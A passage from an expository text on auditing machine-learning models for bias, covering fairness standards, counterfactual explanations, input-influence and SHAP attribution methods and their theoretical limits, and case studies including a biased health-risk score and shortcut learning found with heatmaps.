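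The difference between these rates, 25 percentage points, is the group disparity. A model with equal rates for all groups satisfies demographic parity. US employment regulators use a looser standard, under which every group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Group B's rate is 37.5% of group A's, which is below that threshold.

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes two alternatives to equal approval rates that also take account of what people went on to do. Suppose another lender has 100 applicants from each group, of whom 60 in the first and 30 in the second would repay. In both groups, its model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

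| Standard | What should be equal | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share approved | 56% | 38% |
| Equalised odds | Share approved among those who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | Share approved among those who would default | 20% | 20% |
| Calibration | Share who repay among those approved | 86% | 63% |

This model satisfies equalised odds but fails the other two standards. The same conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether prisoners would reoffend after release. The news organisation ProPublica called the score racially discriminatory because it violated equalised odds. Northpointe, which made the score, replied that it was calibrated. Loftus and colleagues recount that other researchers then proved a model can't satisfy both standards unless it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in each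 group. Lenders have another problem with equalised odds because they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

Results for small groups are unreliable whichever standard an auditor picks. If a group's true approval rate is 40%, the same as everyone else's, but only ten of its members apply, the lender has a 38% chance of approving three or fewer and appearing to break the 80% rule. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should replace fixed thresholds with statistical tests suited to the group's size, and should calculate the smallest disparity they could detect with the available data. A fixed threshold can also miss a real disparity. For example, approval rates of 33% and 40% satisfy the 80% rule even with a million applicants, when chance can't explain the gap.

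A gap between groups may also have a legitimate explanation. Ferrara proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for the features relevant to the task. The test requires no queries to the model, but its result depends on which features the auditor accepts as relevant. For example, among the invented lender's applicants with the same income and postcode, the two groups have identical approval rates. If the auditor accepts only income as relevant, the two groups' approval rates among people with steady incomes are 80% and 30%.

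### What it means to change only race

Ayres and Siegelman controlled their testers' clothes and speech but not their accents. *Testing discrimination in practice* defends this choice on the grounds that an accent is part of what people understand by race, so removing it would remove some of the trait under study. The same could be true of clothes and manner. If dealers charge some buyers more because of how they dress or talk, and associate that manner with being Black, then a test with a shared script misses part of the discrimination. The chapter therefore treats such results as lower bounds on discrimination.

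The alternative is to let testers behave as they naturally would and compare the prices they get. This is reasonable for car sales, because nothing about the buyer would justify a higher price. It is less useful for hiring, where candidates differ in ways that an employer may legitimately consider.

The same problem arises with a record in a database. Suppose that ethnicity affects where people live, perhaps through past discrimination in housing, and that this explains the whole difference in postcodes between groups A and B. Take 100 members of group B with steady incomes. The lender refuses the 70 who live outside the favoured postcodes. If all 100 had belonged to group A but kept their present addresses, the lender would still have refused those 70. If we let their addresses change with their group, 80 of the 100 would have lived in favoured postcodes. At most 30 of those 80 already do,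 so at least 50 of the 70 refused applicants would have got the loan.

Kusner and Loftus favour counterfactual fairness, which requires that a model's output for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with all the consequences of that difference. Checking this requires a causal model, a diagram of which features affect which others. In their work-visa example, an applicant's country of origin affects their religion and may also affect the decision directly. Data alone usually can't show whether religion has its own effect on the decision, because causal models with and without that link may fit the records equally well. Investigators also need experiments, expert knowledge and assumptions about unmeasured factors. A simple paired test, which changes only race, avoids this work but assumes that race has no consequences for the rest of the record.

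### Searching for the nearest different outcome

A paired test changes a trait and checks whether the outcome changes, while a search for a counterfactual explanation starts with a different outcome and looks for a change in the inputs that would produce it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have been offered one on £45,000. In their definition, all features the explanation doesn't mention stay the same, and the change is ideally as small as possible.

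To find it, they look for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises outputs far from the desired output y′, and the second penalises distance from the person's real record x. The search raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Because the search can end at a poor solution, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations, which may be more useful if the best one requires a change the person can't make.

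The distance measure determines what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of people's distances from the feature's median value. Dividing by it makes a change of £5,000 count for less where incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to give solutions that alter only a few features, so they are easier to understand.

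Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction, which is 0 on the model's scale. The answers depended heavily on how they measured distance. With ordinary squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7, and a value of −1 for race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. To avoid impossible values for race, they ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then kept the closer result. The recommended distance gave the following results.

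| Student | Recorded race | Predicted score | Exam score | Nearest change that gives an average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 0.17 | 39.0 | Exam score of 34.0 |
| 2 | White | 0.54 | 48.0 | Exam score of 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | −0.77 | 28.0 | Exam score of 33.5, and white |
| 4 | Black | −0.83 | 28.5 | Exam score of 35.8, and white |
| 5 | White | −0.57 | 18.3 | Exam score of 34.9 |

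The third and fourth results are evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. The other three students would not have learned this from their own results, though the same network scored them. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged can't show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the inputs the decision depends on.

The invented lender's applicants would have the same difficulty. For the one who scored 60, the nearest change that leads to approval is a different postcode. For another refused applicant, who has a favoured postcode but no steady income, it is a steady income. The second explanation doesn't show that the lender uses postcodes, and neither explanation shows that favoured postcodes are much rarer in one ethnic group.

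Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals mainly to help people understand, contest or reverse decisions about themselves. They think large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to uncover systematic bias. Their search method relies on the model's gradients, so anyone who can only query the model needs a slower method.

### Tracing a disparity to its source

An auditor who has found a gap between groups will want to know which features produce it. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, combine changes to the inputs with comparisons between groups. They choose a quantity Q that can be calculated from a model's decisions, and measure how much it changes when they scramble one feature:

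influence of feature i on Q = Q(real data) − Q(data with feature i randomised)

Datta and colleagues randomise a feature by replacing each person's value with one drawn independently from the whole population. The quantity of interest, Q, could be one applicant's chance of approval or the approval rate for women. To study bias, they set Q to the size of the disparity between two groups.

For the invented lender, Q starts at 25 percentage points. If groups A and B are equally large, 55% of all applicants live in favoured postcodes. Randomising the postcodes gives both groups an approval rate of 0.5 × 0.55 = 27.5%, which removes the disparity, so postcode's influence is the full 25 points. Randomising income leaves the rates at 40% and 15%, so its influence on the disparity is zero. Yet randomising income changes the outcome for 27.5% of applicants, while randomising postcode changes it for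 24.75%. A ranking of the main factors behind decisions would therefore put income first, and an auditor relying on it could miss the source of the gap.

Datta and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that use US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained four types of model with sex as an input and then without it. Removing sex reduced its measured influence to zero, but the correlation between sex and the prediction stayed between 0.21 and 0.22 for all four. In another test on these data, with sex included, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by 9 points, and randomising sex narrowed it by 7.

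A feature correlated with a protected attribute doesn't necessarily widen the gap between groups. In a model trained to predict arrests from a survey of young Americans, drug use history was correlated with race, but randomising it increased the racial disparity by 8 points. Deleting every suspected proxy could therefore make a model's outcomes less equal. Wachter and colleagues mention an experiment in which restricting models mostly to features that people considered fair slightly increased racial bias and made the predictions less accurate.

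Randomising one feature at a time can miss effects that need two changes. For example, the invented lender would still refuse an applicant with neither a steady income nor a favoured postcode if only one of these changed. Datta and colleagues found that no single feature had any influence on the outcome for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined in the census data. They therefore also randomise sets of features and use Shapley values to divide the joint effect among them.

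### Guessing a person's group from their attributions

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, look for bias in the attributions themselves. They calculate Shapley values for each person's prediction, leaving out the protected attribute, and train a second model to predict the person's group from those values alone. They then test the second model on new people and measure its AUC, which is the probability that it correctly tells apart two randomly chosen people, one from each group. An AUC of 0.5 means the second model does no better than chance.

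If the invented lender's applicants are compared with the whole population, their attributions show whether they live in a favoured postcode, and the best possible guesser using those attributions would score 0.75. A guesser that saw only the decisions would score 0.625, because a refusal could be due to income or postcode.

Mougan and colleagues prove that if the attributions contain no information about group membership, the outputs contain none either. This follows from completeness, since the attributions add up to the output apart from a constant. The reverse isn't true. Suppose a hiring model gives most members of one group 10 points for exams and 20 for experience, and most members of another group 20 for exams and 10 for experience. Everyone totals 30, so the outputs don't differ between the groups, but the attributions usually reveal which group a person belongs to.

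The attribution given to the protected attribute can miss bias if it is the only thing examined. In one of Mougan and colleagues' examples, the model's scores are −1 or 1 in one group and −2 or 2 in the other. The average score is zero in both groups, and even conditional attribution gives group membership a value of zero, although the two groups' scores differ.

Using attributions also avoided a false alarm in tests on invented data. When one input was related to group membership but irrelevant to the target, the guesser that used attributions stayed close to 0.5, while one that used the raw inputs wrongly raised an alarm. On US income data, Mougan and colleagues compared pairs of racial groups and found that attributions revealed more about race than predictions did. Education was a major source of the difference, and hours worked mattered less.

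They call their condition a definition of equal treatment, which seems too strong. The imagined hiring model applies the same formula to everyone, and the groups differ only in exam results and experience. The test would also flag a lender for using income if one group earned less. The test can show that a model relies on features whose values differ between groups, but someone still has to judge whether that reliance is acceptable. Datta and colleagues accept this limit for their own method, calling it a diagnostic tool rather than a definition of fairness.

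### The data each test needs

The choice of test often depends on the available records. Comparing groups is impossible if nobody has recorded or estimated who belongs to which group.

| Test | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Paired test | Permission to query the model, and realistic records to alter |
| Counterfactual explanation | One person's record, queries or gradients, and the usual spread of each feature |
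| Approval rates by group | Past decisions and each person's group, but no access to the model |
| Equalised odds or calibration | The same, plus what later happened to each person |
| Quantitative input influence on a disparity | Permission to query the model, and a set of real records with each person's group |
| Guessing groups from attributions | The same, with enough people to train and test a second model |
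| Check of the prediction target | Scores, groups and a separate measure of what the score is supposed to represent |

### A health score with the wrong target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, is the best-known check of a prediction target. The study examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sold the score, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Becker's Hospital Review in *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year.

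The score's inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race, so a paired test on race would have found no difference. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

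The developers had trained the model to predict the next year's medical costs, which it did about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A check of calibration against cost would have found little wrong. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. Accurate predictions of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. Researchers call this label bias, where the "label" is the prediction target.

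To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The hospital's doctors, who made many of the final enrolment decisions, corrected only a small part of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

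The researchers then trained new models in the same way on different targets. All of them excluded race.

| Prediction target | Share of all costs in the highest-risk group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group | Black share of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

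Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It also made the model better at finding ill patients and somewhat worse at finding expensive ones. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A trial version kept the same kinds of inputs and the same training process but predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

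Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they had the model's inputs, outputs and training target as well as the patients' later health. They note that researchers outside a company usually have to infer such causes from the disparities they can observe.

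## When is a list of main factors misleading?

When income tops a list of factors, a refused loan applicant may conclude that earning more would help. A regulator may conclude that the lender's next model will also rely on income, and an analyst may conclude that income predicts repayment. Each conclusion can be false even if the lender calculated the attributions correctly.

### Predicting the effect of a change

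Three imaginary models score applicants on income alone. In each, the score follows a straight line between the incomes shown and keeps the same slope above £50,000. The applicant earns £50,000, and the baseline is someone who earns £20,000.

| Model | Score at £20,000 | Score at £40,000 | Score at £50,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning £1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 1 point more |
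| B | 40 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 1 point less |
| C | 70 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 1 point more |

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete, meaning that their attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the baseline's. With only one feature, that feature's attribution equals the whole difference. This difference is the same for models A and B, so their attributions are the same, even though a pay rise would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. Model C gives the same scores as A to everyone who earns more than £40,000, but its attribution is zero.

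Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every complete and linear method. For any attribution to a feature and any behaviour of the model near the applicant, they can construct a model that has both. They keep the chosen behaviour near the applicant and change the model further away, where the baseline lies, until the attribution reaches the chosen value. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because it makes the attribution to income depend only on income's own term.

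To show what this means for someone reading an attribution, they treat the reader's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. The applicant sees the attributions and applies some rule to them, such as answering "raise" whenever income's attribution is positive. The rule's sensitivity is its lowest chance of answering "raise" among all the possible models for which that is true. Its specificity is its lowest chance of answering "lower" among all those for which that is true. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, and someone who always answers "raise" gets 1 and 0. The theorem is that no rule based on the attributions can beat this trade-off:

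sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof makes two main assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary within a neighbourhood of the applicant's value, and part of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the type of model must be flexible enough to represent functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are. The theorem does not cover the invented lender's model because that model's features can only be 0 or 1.

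Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures, so one misleading pair of models is enough to prove the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also checked how often attributions mislead on average. For a simple family of one-feature curves, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random, the sign of the attribution differed from the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

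They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three were collections of images. For a sample of cases, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. They used the attributions to predict which direction of change would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

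In practice, people may read too much into an attribution near zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on a trial's measure of survival. That conclusion requires evidence about what happens when the rule changes.

For a model, such evidence is often easy to get. Anyone who can query it can enter £1,000 more income and look at the score. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a range, an investigator can try random values. Suppose the effect reaches at least ε somewhere in a range of width δ, and the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature. The effect must then be present over a stretch about 2ε/L wide, and n random queries will find it with probability

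1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, one query has a 40% chance of finding the effect and five have a 92% chance. The test never flags a feature that has no effect. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a better than 90% chance of detecting sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark.

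### When attributions do carry information

The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. If income adds the same number of points per pound everywhere, dividing the attribution by the difference in income from the baseline gives that number. Additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature, are a harder case. Models A, B and C are all additive, since they have only one feature, and we couldn't tell A from B using one applicant's attribution.

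Attributions for many applicants can show how a pay rise would change an additive model's output. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP with independent removal recovers the curves of such a model. Each attribution is the height of the curve at one person's value, relative to the curve's average height. Plotting many applicants' income attributions against their incomes would therefore draw the income curve, and its slope would show the effect of a pay rise.

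Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it helps someone who knows a model's output for one case rule out more possible outputs for other cases. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because a deep enough tree can produce almost any outputs for other cases while keeping the same attributions. It becomes informative once the person knows a limit on the tree's depth. A gradient is informative if there are limits on both the slope and how quickly the slope can change.

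Counterfactual explanations have a similar weakness. If a lender reports the smallest change that would reverse a refusal, the applicant knows that every smaller change would fail. Practical search methods usually can't guarantee that they have found the smallest change, and without that guarantee the explanation is uninformative for complicated models. Günther and colleagues suggest giving evidence of the model's stability along with the explanation. For example, a lender could state that the score never falls as income rises, which would rule out model B.

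### Retraining and the order of factors

Training usually involves chance, such as random starting values for a neural network's weights, so two runs on the same data can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. This is especially likely if the features are collinear (strongly correlated), because a model can often use one in place of the other.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, which is different from completeness in SHAP.

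To prove this, suppose that one training run produces a model that relies more on income, and another produces a model that relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model, so the ranking is unfaithful to that model. The same argument works if the debt ratio comes first. It requires only that different runs can reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues show that this happens when two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them.

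Their remedy, called DASH, gives up completeness. An analyst trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds and averages the absolute SHAP values for each feature. To decide whether two features are tied, the analyst takes the difference between their values in each model and calculates

Z = |average difference| / (s / √M)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and M is the number of models. If Z is below 1.96, the analyst reports a tie. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of correlated features flipped in 18.7% of comparisons between single models and in 3.7% after averaging. Some pairs need many more models. For two measurements of tumour size in a breast-cancer dataset, the order still flipped about 30% of the time with 25 models.

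Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. But their description of a lender's main reason for refusal as a "coin flip" seems too strong, because the odds are even only if the two correlated features are equally important. In their simulation of refusal notices, the reasons didn't change between models when the correlation was 0.5 to 0.7, and 28% of them changed when it was 0.9.

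Stability may also be the wrong goal. One particular model refuses an applicant, and if that model relied mostly on income, a notice that names income is accurate even if a retrained model would have relied on debt. Averaged attributions instead describe what the training procedure tends to produce. Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction and suggest that people debugging a deployed model use its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability.

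For scientific or medical conclusions, though, instability is a serious problem. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 attribution methods on models that read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The study used 873,710 recordings and trained ten models for each of nine diagnoses, changing only the random starting weights. All the models were accurate, with average AUCs above 0.95. Each method produced heatmaps of the parts of a recording that a model appeared to rely on, but for most methods the average correlation between two retrained models' heatmaps was only between 0.41 and 0.65. A doctor who used one model's heatmap to look for a new sign of disease might find a different sign after retraining.

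High stability doesn't make a method trustworthy either. SmoothGrad, the most stable method, had a correlation of 0.82 between retrained models. Arends and colleagues also replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to diagnose. Most methods' heatmaps then lost all resemblance to the originals, but SmoothGrad's kept some. Its stability may therefore come partly from patterns in the recording that are unrelated to what the model learned.

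### Disagreement between models and between methods

Models can make identical decisions for different reasons. With the same threshold of 70, the formula 20 + 25I + 25P would approve exactly the same people as the invented lender's. For an applicant with all three advantages, compared with someone who has none, the Shapley values are

| Formula | Income | Employment | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
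| 20 + 30I + 10E + 20IP | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 + 25I + 25P | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Postcode ties as the least important factor under the first formula and as the most important under the second. Each list accurately describes its own formula, so anyone who studies only the decisions cannot choose between them.

Models that make the same predictions can have different main factors. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP feature rankings of pairs of such models, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed much more than models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models. A linear model can't represent an effect that depends on two features together, so it divides the credit among the features differently. In one example, a tree-based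 model and a linear model both rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was previous convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear model.

Different methods also disagree about the same model. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the factors behind the same prediction was below 0.5. In the electrocardiogram study, methods based on similar mathematics sometimes agreed closely, but correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low.

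Defenders of attribution reply that methods which calculate different quantities shouldn't be expected to agree. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods treat related features and joint effects, and looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. The reply is mathematically sound, but it helps only people who know which method produced their list. An applicant who receives four reasons for a refusal usually doesn't know that another method might have given four different ones.

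### Grouping features that work together

Part of the difficulty is that each feature must be given a single number. For the invented lender, income adds 30 points on its own and postcode adds none, but together they add 50, so no pair of numbers can describe all three effects.

You, Qu and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Sum-of-Parts*. They consider functions in which features multiply each other, and add up the errors that per-feature numbers make over every possible combination of features. For these functions, even the best possible numbers leave an error, and the smallest error they could calculate grew exponentially with the number of features. An explanation that can also give numbers to groups of features can reduce the error to zero, using no more groups than the formula has terms. For the lender, 30 points for income, 10 for employment and 20 for income and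 postcode together reproduce every score exactly.

The right groups are hard to find in a model with no readable formula. Weiqiu You and colleagues train a system to choose groups of words or image patches, make a prediction from each group, and add up the predictions. Grouping also helps with collinear features. A lender could report income and debt ratio as a single factor instead of choosing arbitrarily between them, though grouping usually makes the explanation less detailed.

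### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can make a model's predictions more accurate even if it is unrelated to what the model predicts. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects blood pressure but is equally common at all ages. Blood pressure also varies with age, so a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is unusual. Age therefore improves the diagnosis, though it can't predict the disease on its own.

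The simplest mathematical case that Haufe and colleagues use is

X₁ = Y − X₂

Suppose an employer wants to predict who would do a job well (Y = 1) or badly (Y = 0). The employer's test gives good workers 1 point and bad workers 0, but it subtracts a point from everyone in group B for a reason unrelated to the job. X₁ is the test score, and X₂ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. Good workers are equally common in both groups, so X₂ is unrelated to Y. The best model adds the missing point back, so its output is X₁ + X₂, which always equals Y.

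The table gives the Shapley values with independent removal, assuming that the four kinds of applicant are equally common and together form the baseline.

| Group | Good worker | Test score | Model's output | Attribution to test | Attribution to group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | No | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

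For a good worker in group B, group membership gets all the credit for the high output and the test gets none. The average absolute credit across everyone is 0.5 for each feature. But knowing only an applicant's group wouldn't help the employer predict whether the applicant is a good worker. Conditional removal doesn't solve the problem, since it still gives group membership 0.25 for the good worker in group B, the same as the test.

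*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains such cases as collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence; here, ability and group both influence the test score. Ability and group are unrelated among all applicants but related among applicants with the same test score. For example, among applicants who score 0, everyone in group B is a good worker and everyone in group A is a bad one.

Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can all credit suppressors. The usual test of an attribution removes the top features and checks whether predictions get worse. This test doesn't reveal the problem, because removing a suppressor does make predictions worse. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that a watermark on an image could receive credit in this way, and an engineer might then wrongly conclude that the model treats the watermark as a sign of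 the answer.

One remedy is to measure how each feature on its own relates to the model's output. In the employer's case, the output rises with the test score but has the same average in both groups, so group membership gets a score of zero. This approach is well established for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear ones. In a benchmark, its method gave less false credit to suppressors than other methods did.

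Looking at features one at a time can miss important ones because, as *cc-Shapley* points out, two features can each be useless alone but informative together. If a machine fails only when exactly one of two valves is open, and each valve is open half the time, neither valve's position predicts a failure until we know the other's. A method that requires every important feature to be related to the target on its own would miss both valves.

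The ordinary attributions are still accurate. The employer's formula contains X₂, and SHAP correctly reports that the output depends on it, but it would be a mistake to infer that group membership predicts good work. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the question an explanation should answer before designing a method to answer it. An engineer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses, including suppressors, while a doctor looking for causes of disease needs to exclude suppressors.

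### A protected attribute in the list

The model in this example recommends every good worker and no bad ones, so both groups have the same success rate. But if group membership is a protected attribute, a regulator who sees it tied for first place might conclude that the employer favours one group. Deleting group membership would make the results unfair, because a good worker from group B has the same test score as a bad worker from group A, and the employer could no longer tell them apart.

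Whether the employer discriminates depends on which definition of bias the regulator uses. A paired test that changes only the group on an applicant's record would change the output by one point. That is direct use of a protected attribute, which the law may forbid even when the attribute is used to correct an unfair test. But if the applicant had belonged to the other group from the start, the test score would have been different too, and the output would have been the same. With independent removal, a non-zero attribution shows that the output depends on the group entry for at least some records, but not whether that dependence creates or removes a disadvantage.

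A model can be biased on a feature that gets an attribution of zero. Suppose a lender takes 10 points off every woman's score and explains a woman's refusal by comparing her with a woman it narrowly approved. Both applicants are women, so sex gets an attribution of zero, although the deduction may be the reason for the refusal. Developers can also influence a feature's attribution by how they record the feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows how someone could manipulate the rank of age by choosing how to group ages into brackets.

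Equal decisions can hide unequal treatment as well. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagine two approved applicants who are identical except for their group. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. They argue that post-hoc explanations can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because that would require causal assumptions that the model's inputs and outputs can't supply. Finding a particular fault can be much easier. Two queries that differ only in the applicant's sex would reveal the lender's 10-point deduction.

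## Do explanations help people find faults and unfairness?

A paired test can reveal a bias only if somebody thinks to test for it. Explanations might be more useful for faults that nobody suspects, because a list of factors or a heatmap could contain something that shouldn't be there. Researchers have found several serious faults this way. Experiments that give explanations to ordinary users have had much weaker results.

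### Faults that researchers found with heatmaps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 labelled photographs. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique, and both were very good at recognising horses. The researchers explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output and divides it among the pixels. The resulting heatmap highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older model it highlighted the bottom left corner, where a small text tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was distinctive of horses. Accuracy tests had not revealed the problem because the test photographs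 came from the same collection.

The researchers confirmed the fault by editing photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older model's confidence that the picture showed a horse, but hardly changed the neural network's output. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Psychologists call success that relies on an unintended cue a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language.

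The neural network also had a fault, which the researchers missed when they checked heatmaps by hand for all 20 types of object in the collection. They found it with a program called SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps from a whole dataset so that a person can look at a few typical patterns instead of thousands of images. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the borders of the pictures, where the software had added padding to make them square. Aeroplane pictures usually have plain blue sky at the edges, so their padding looked different from that of other pictures. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

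*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. Several groups had published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays, but the groups had taken their positive and negative images from different places. A model can do well on such data by recognising where an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues built similar models, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The models lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

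Heatmaps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. These markers differed in style between the two sources. DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between positive and negative images, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose when an image received a marker typical of the positive set. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the models used differences in how patients were positioned.

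In both studies, the heatmap raised a suspicion and an experiment on the inputs confirmed it. The experiment was necessary because a large attribution doesn't reliably predict what happens when the input changes. Suspicion can also arise without an explanation. The test on Spanish X-rays had already shown that something was wrong, though DeGrave and colleagues warn that such a test can miss shortcuts that also work at the new hospital. Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models designed to detect particular shortcuts, and found that image sharpness and contrast distinguished positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public dataset. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had no such shortcuts.

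A famous example is weaker evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues, who created LIME, used it to show that a model recognised wolves by the snow in the background. They had planted this fault by training the model on pictures of wolves in snow. The example shows that LIME can display such a fault, but not how often people would discover one that nobody had planted.

### Searching without knowing what to look for

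Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, and asked whether explanations would alert her that it relies on a hospital's tag.

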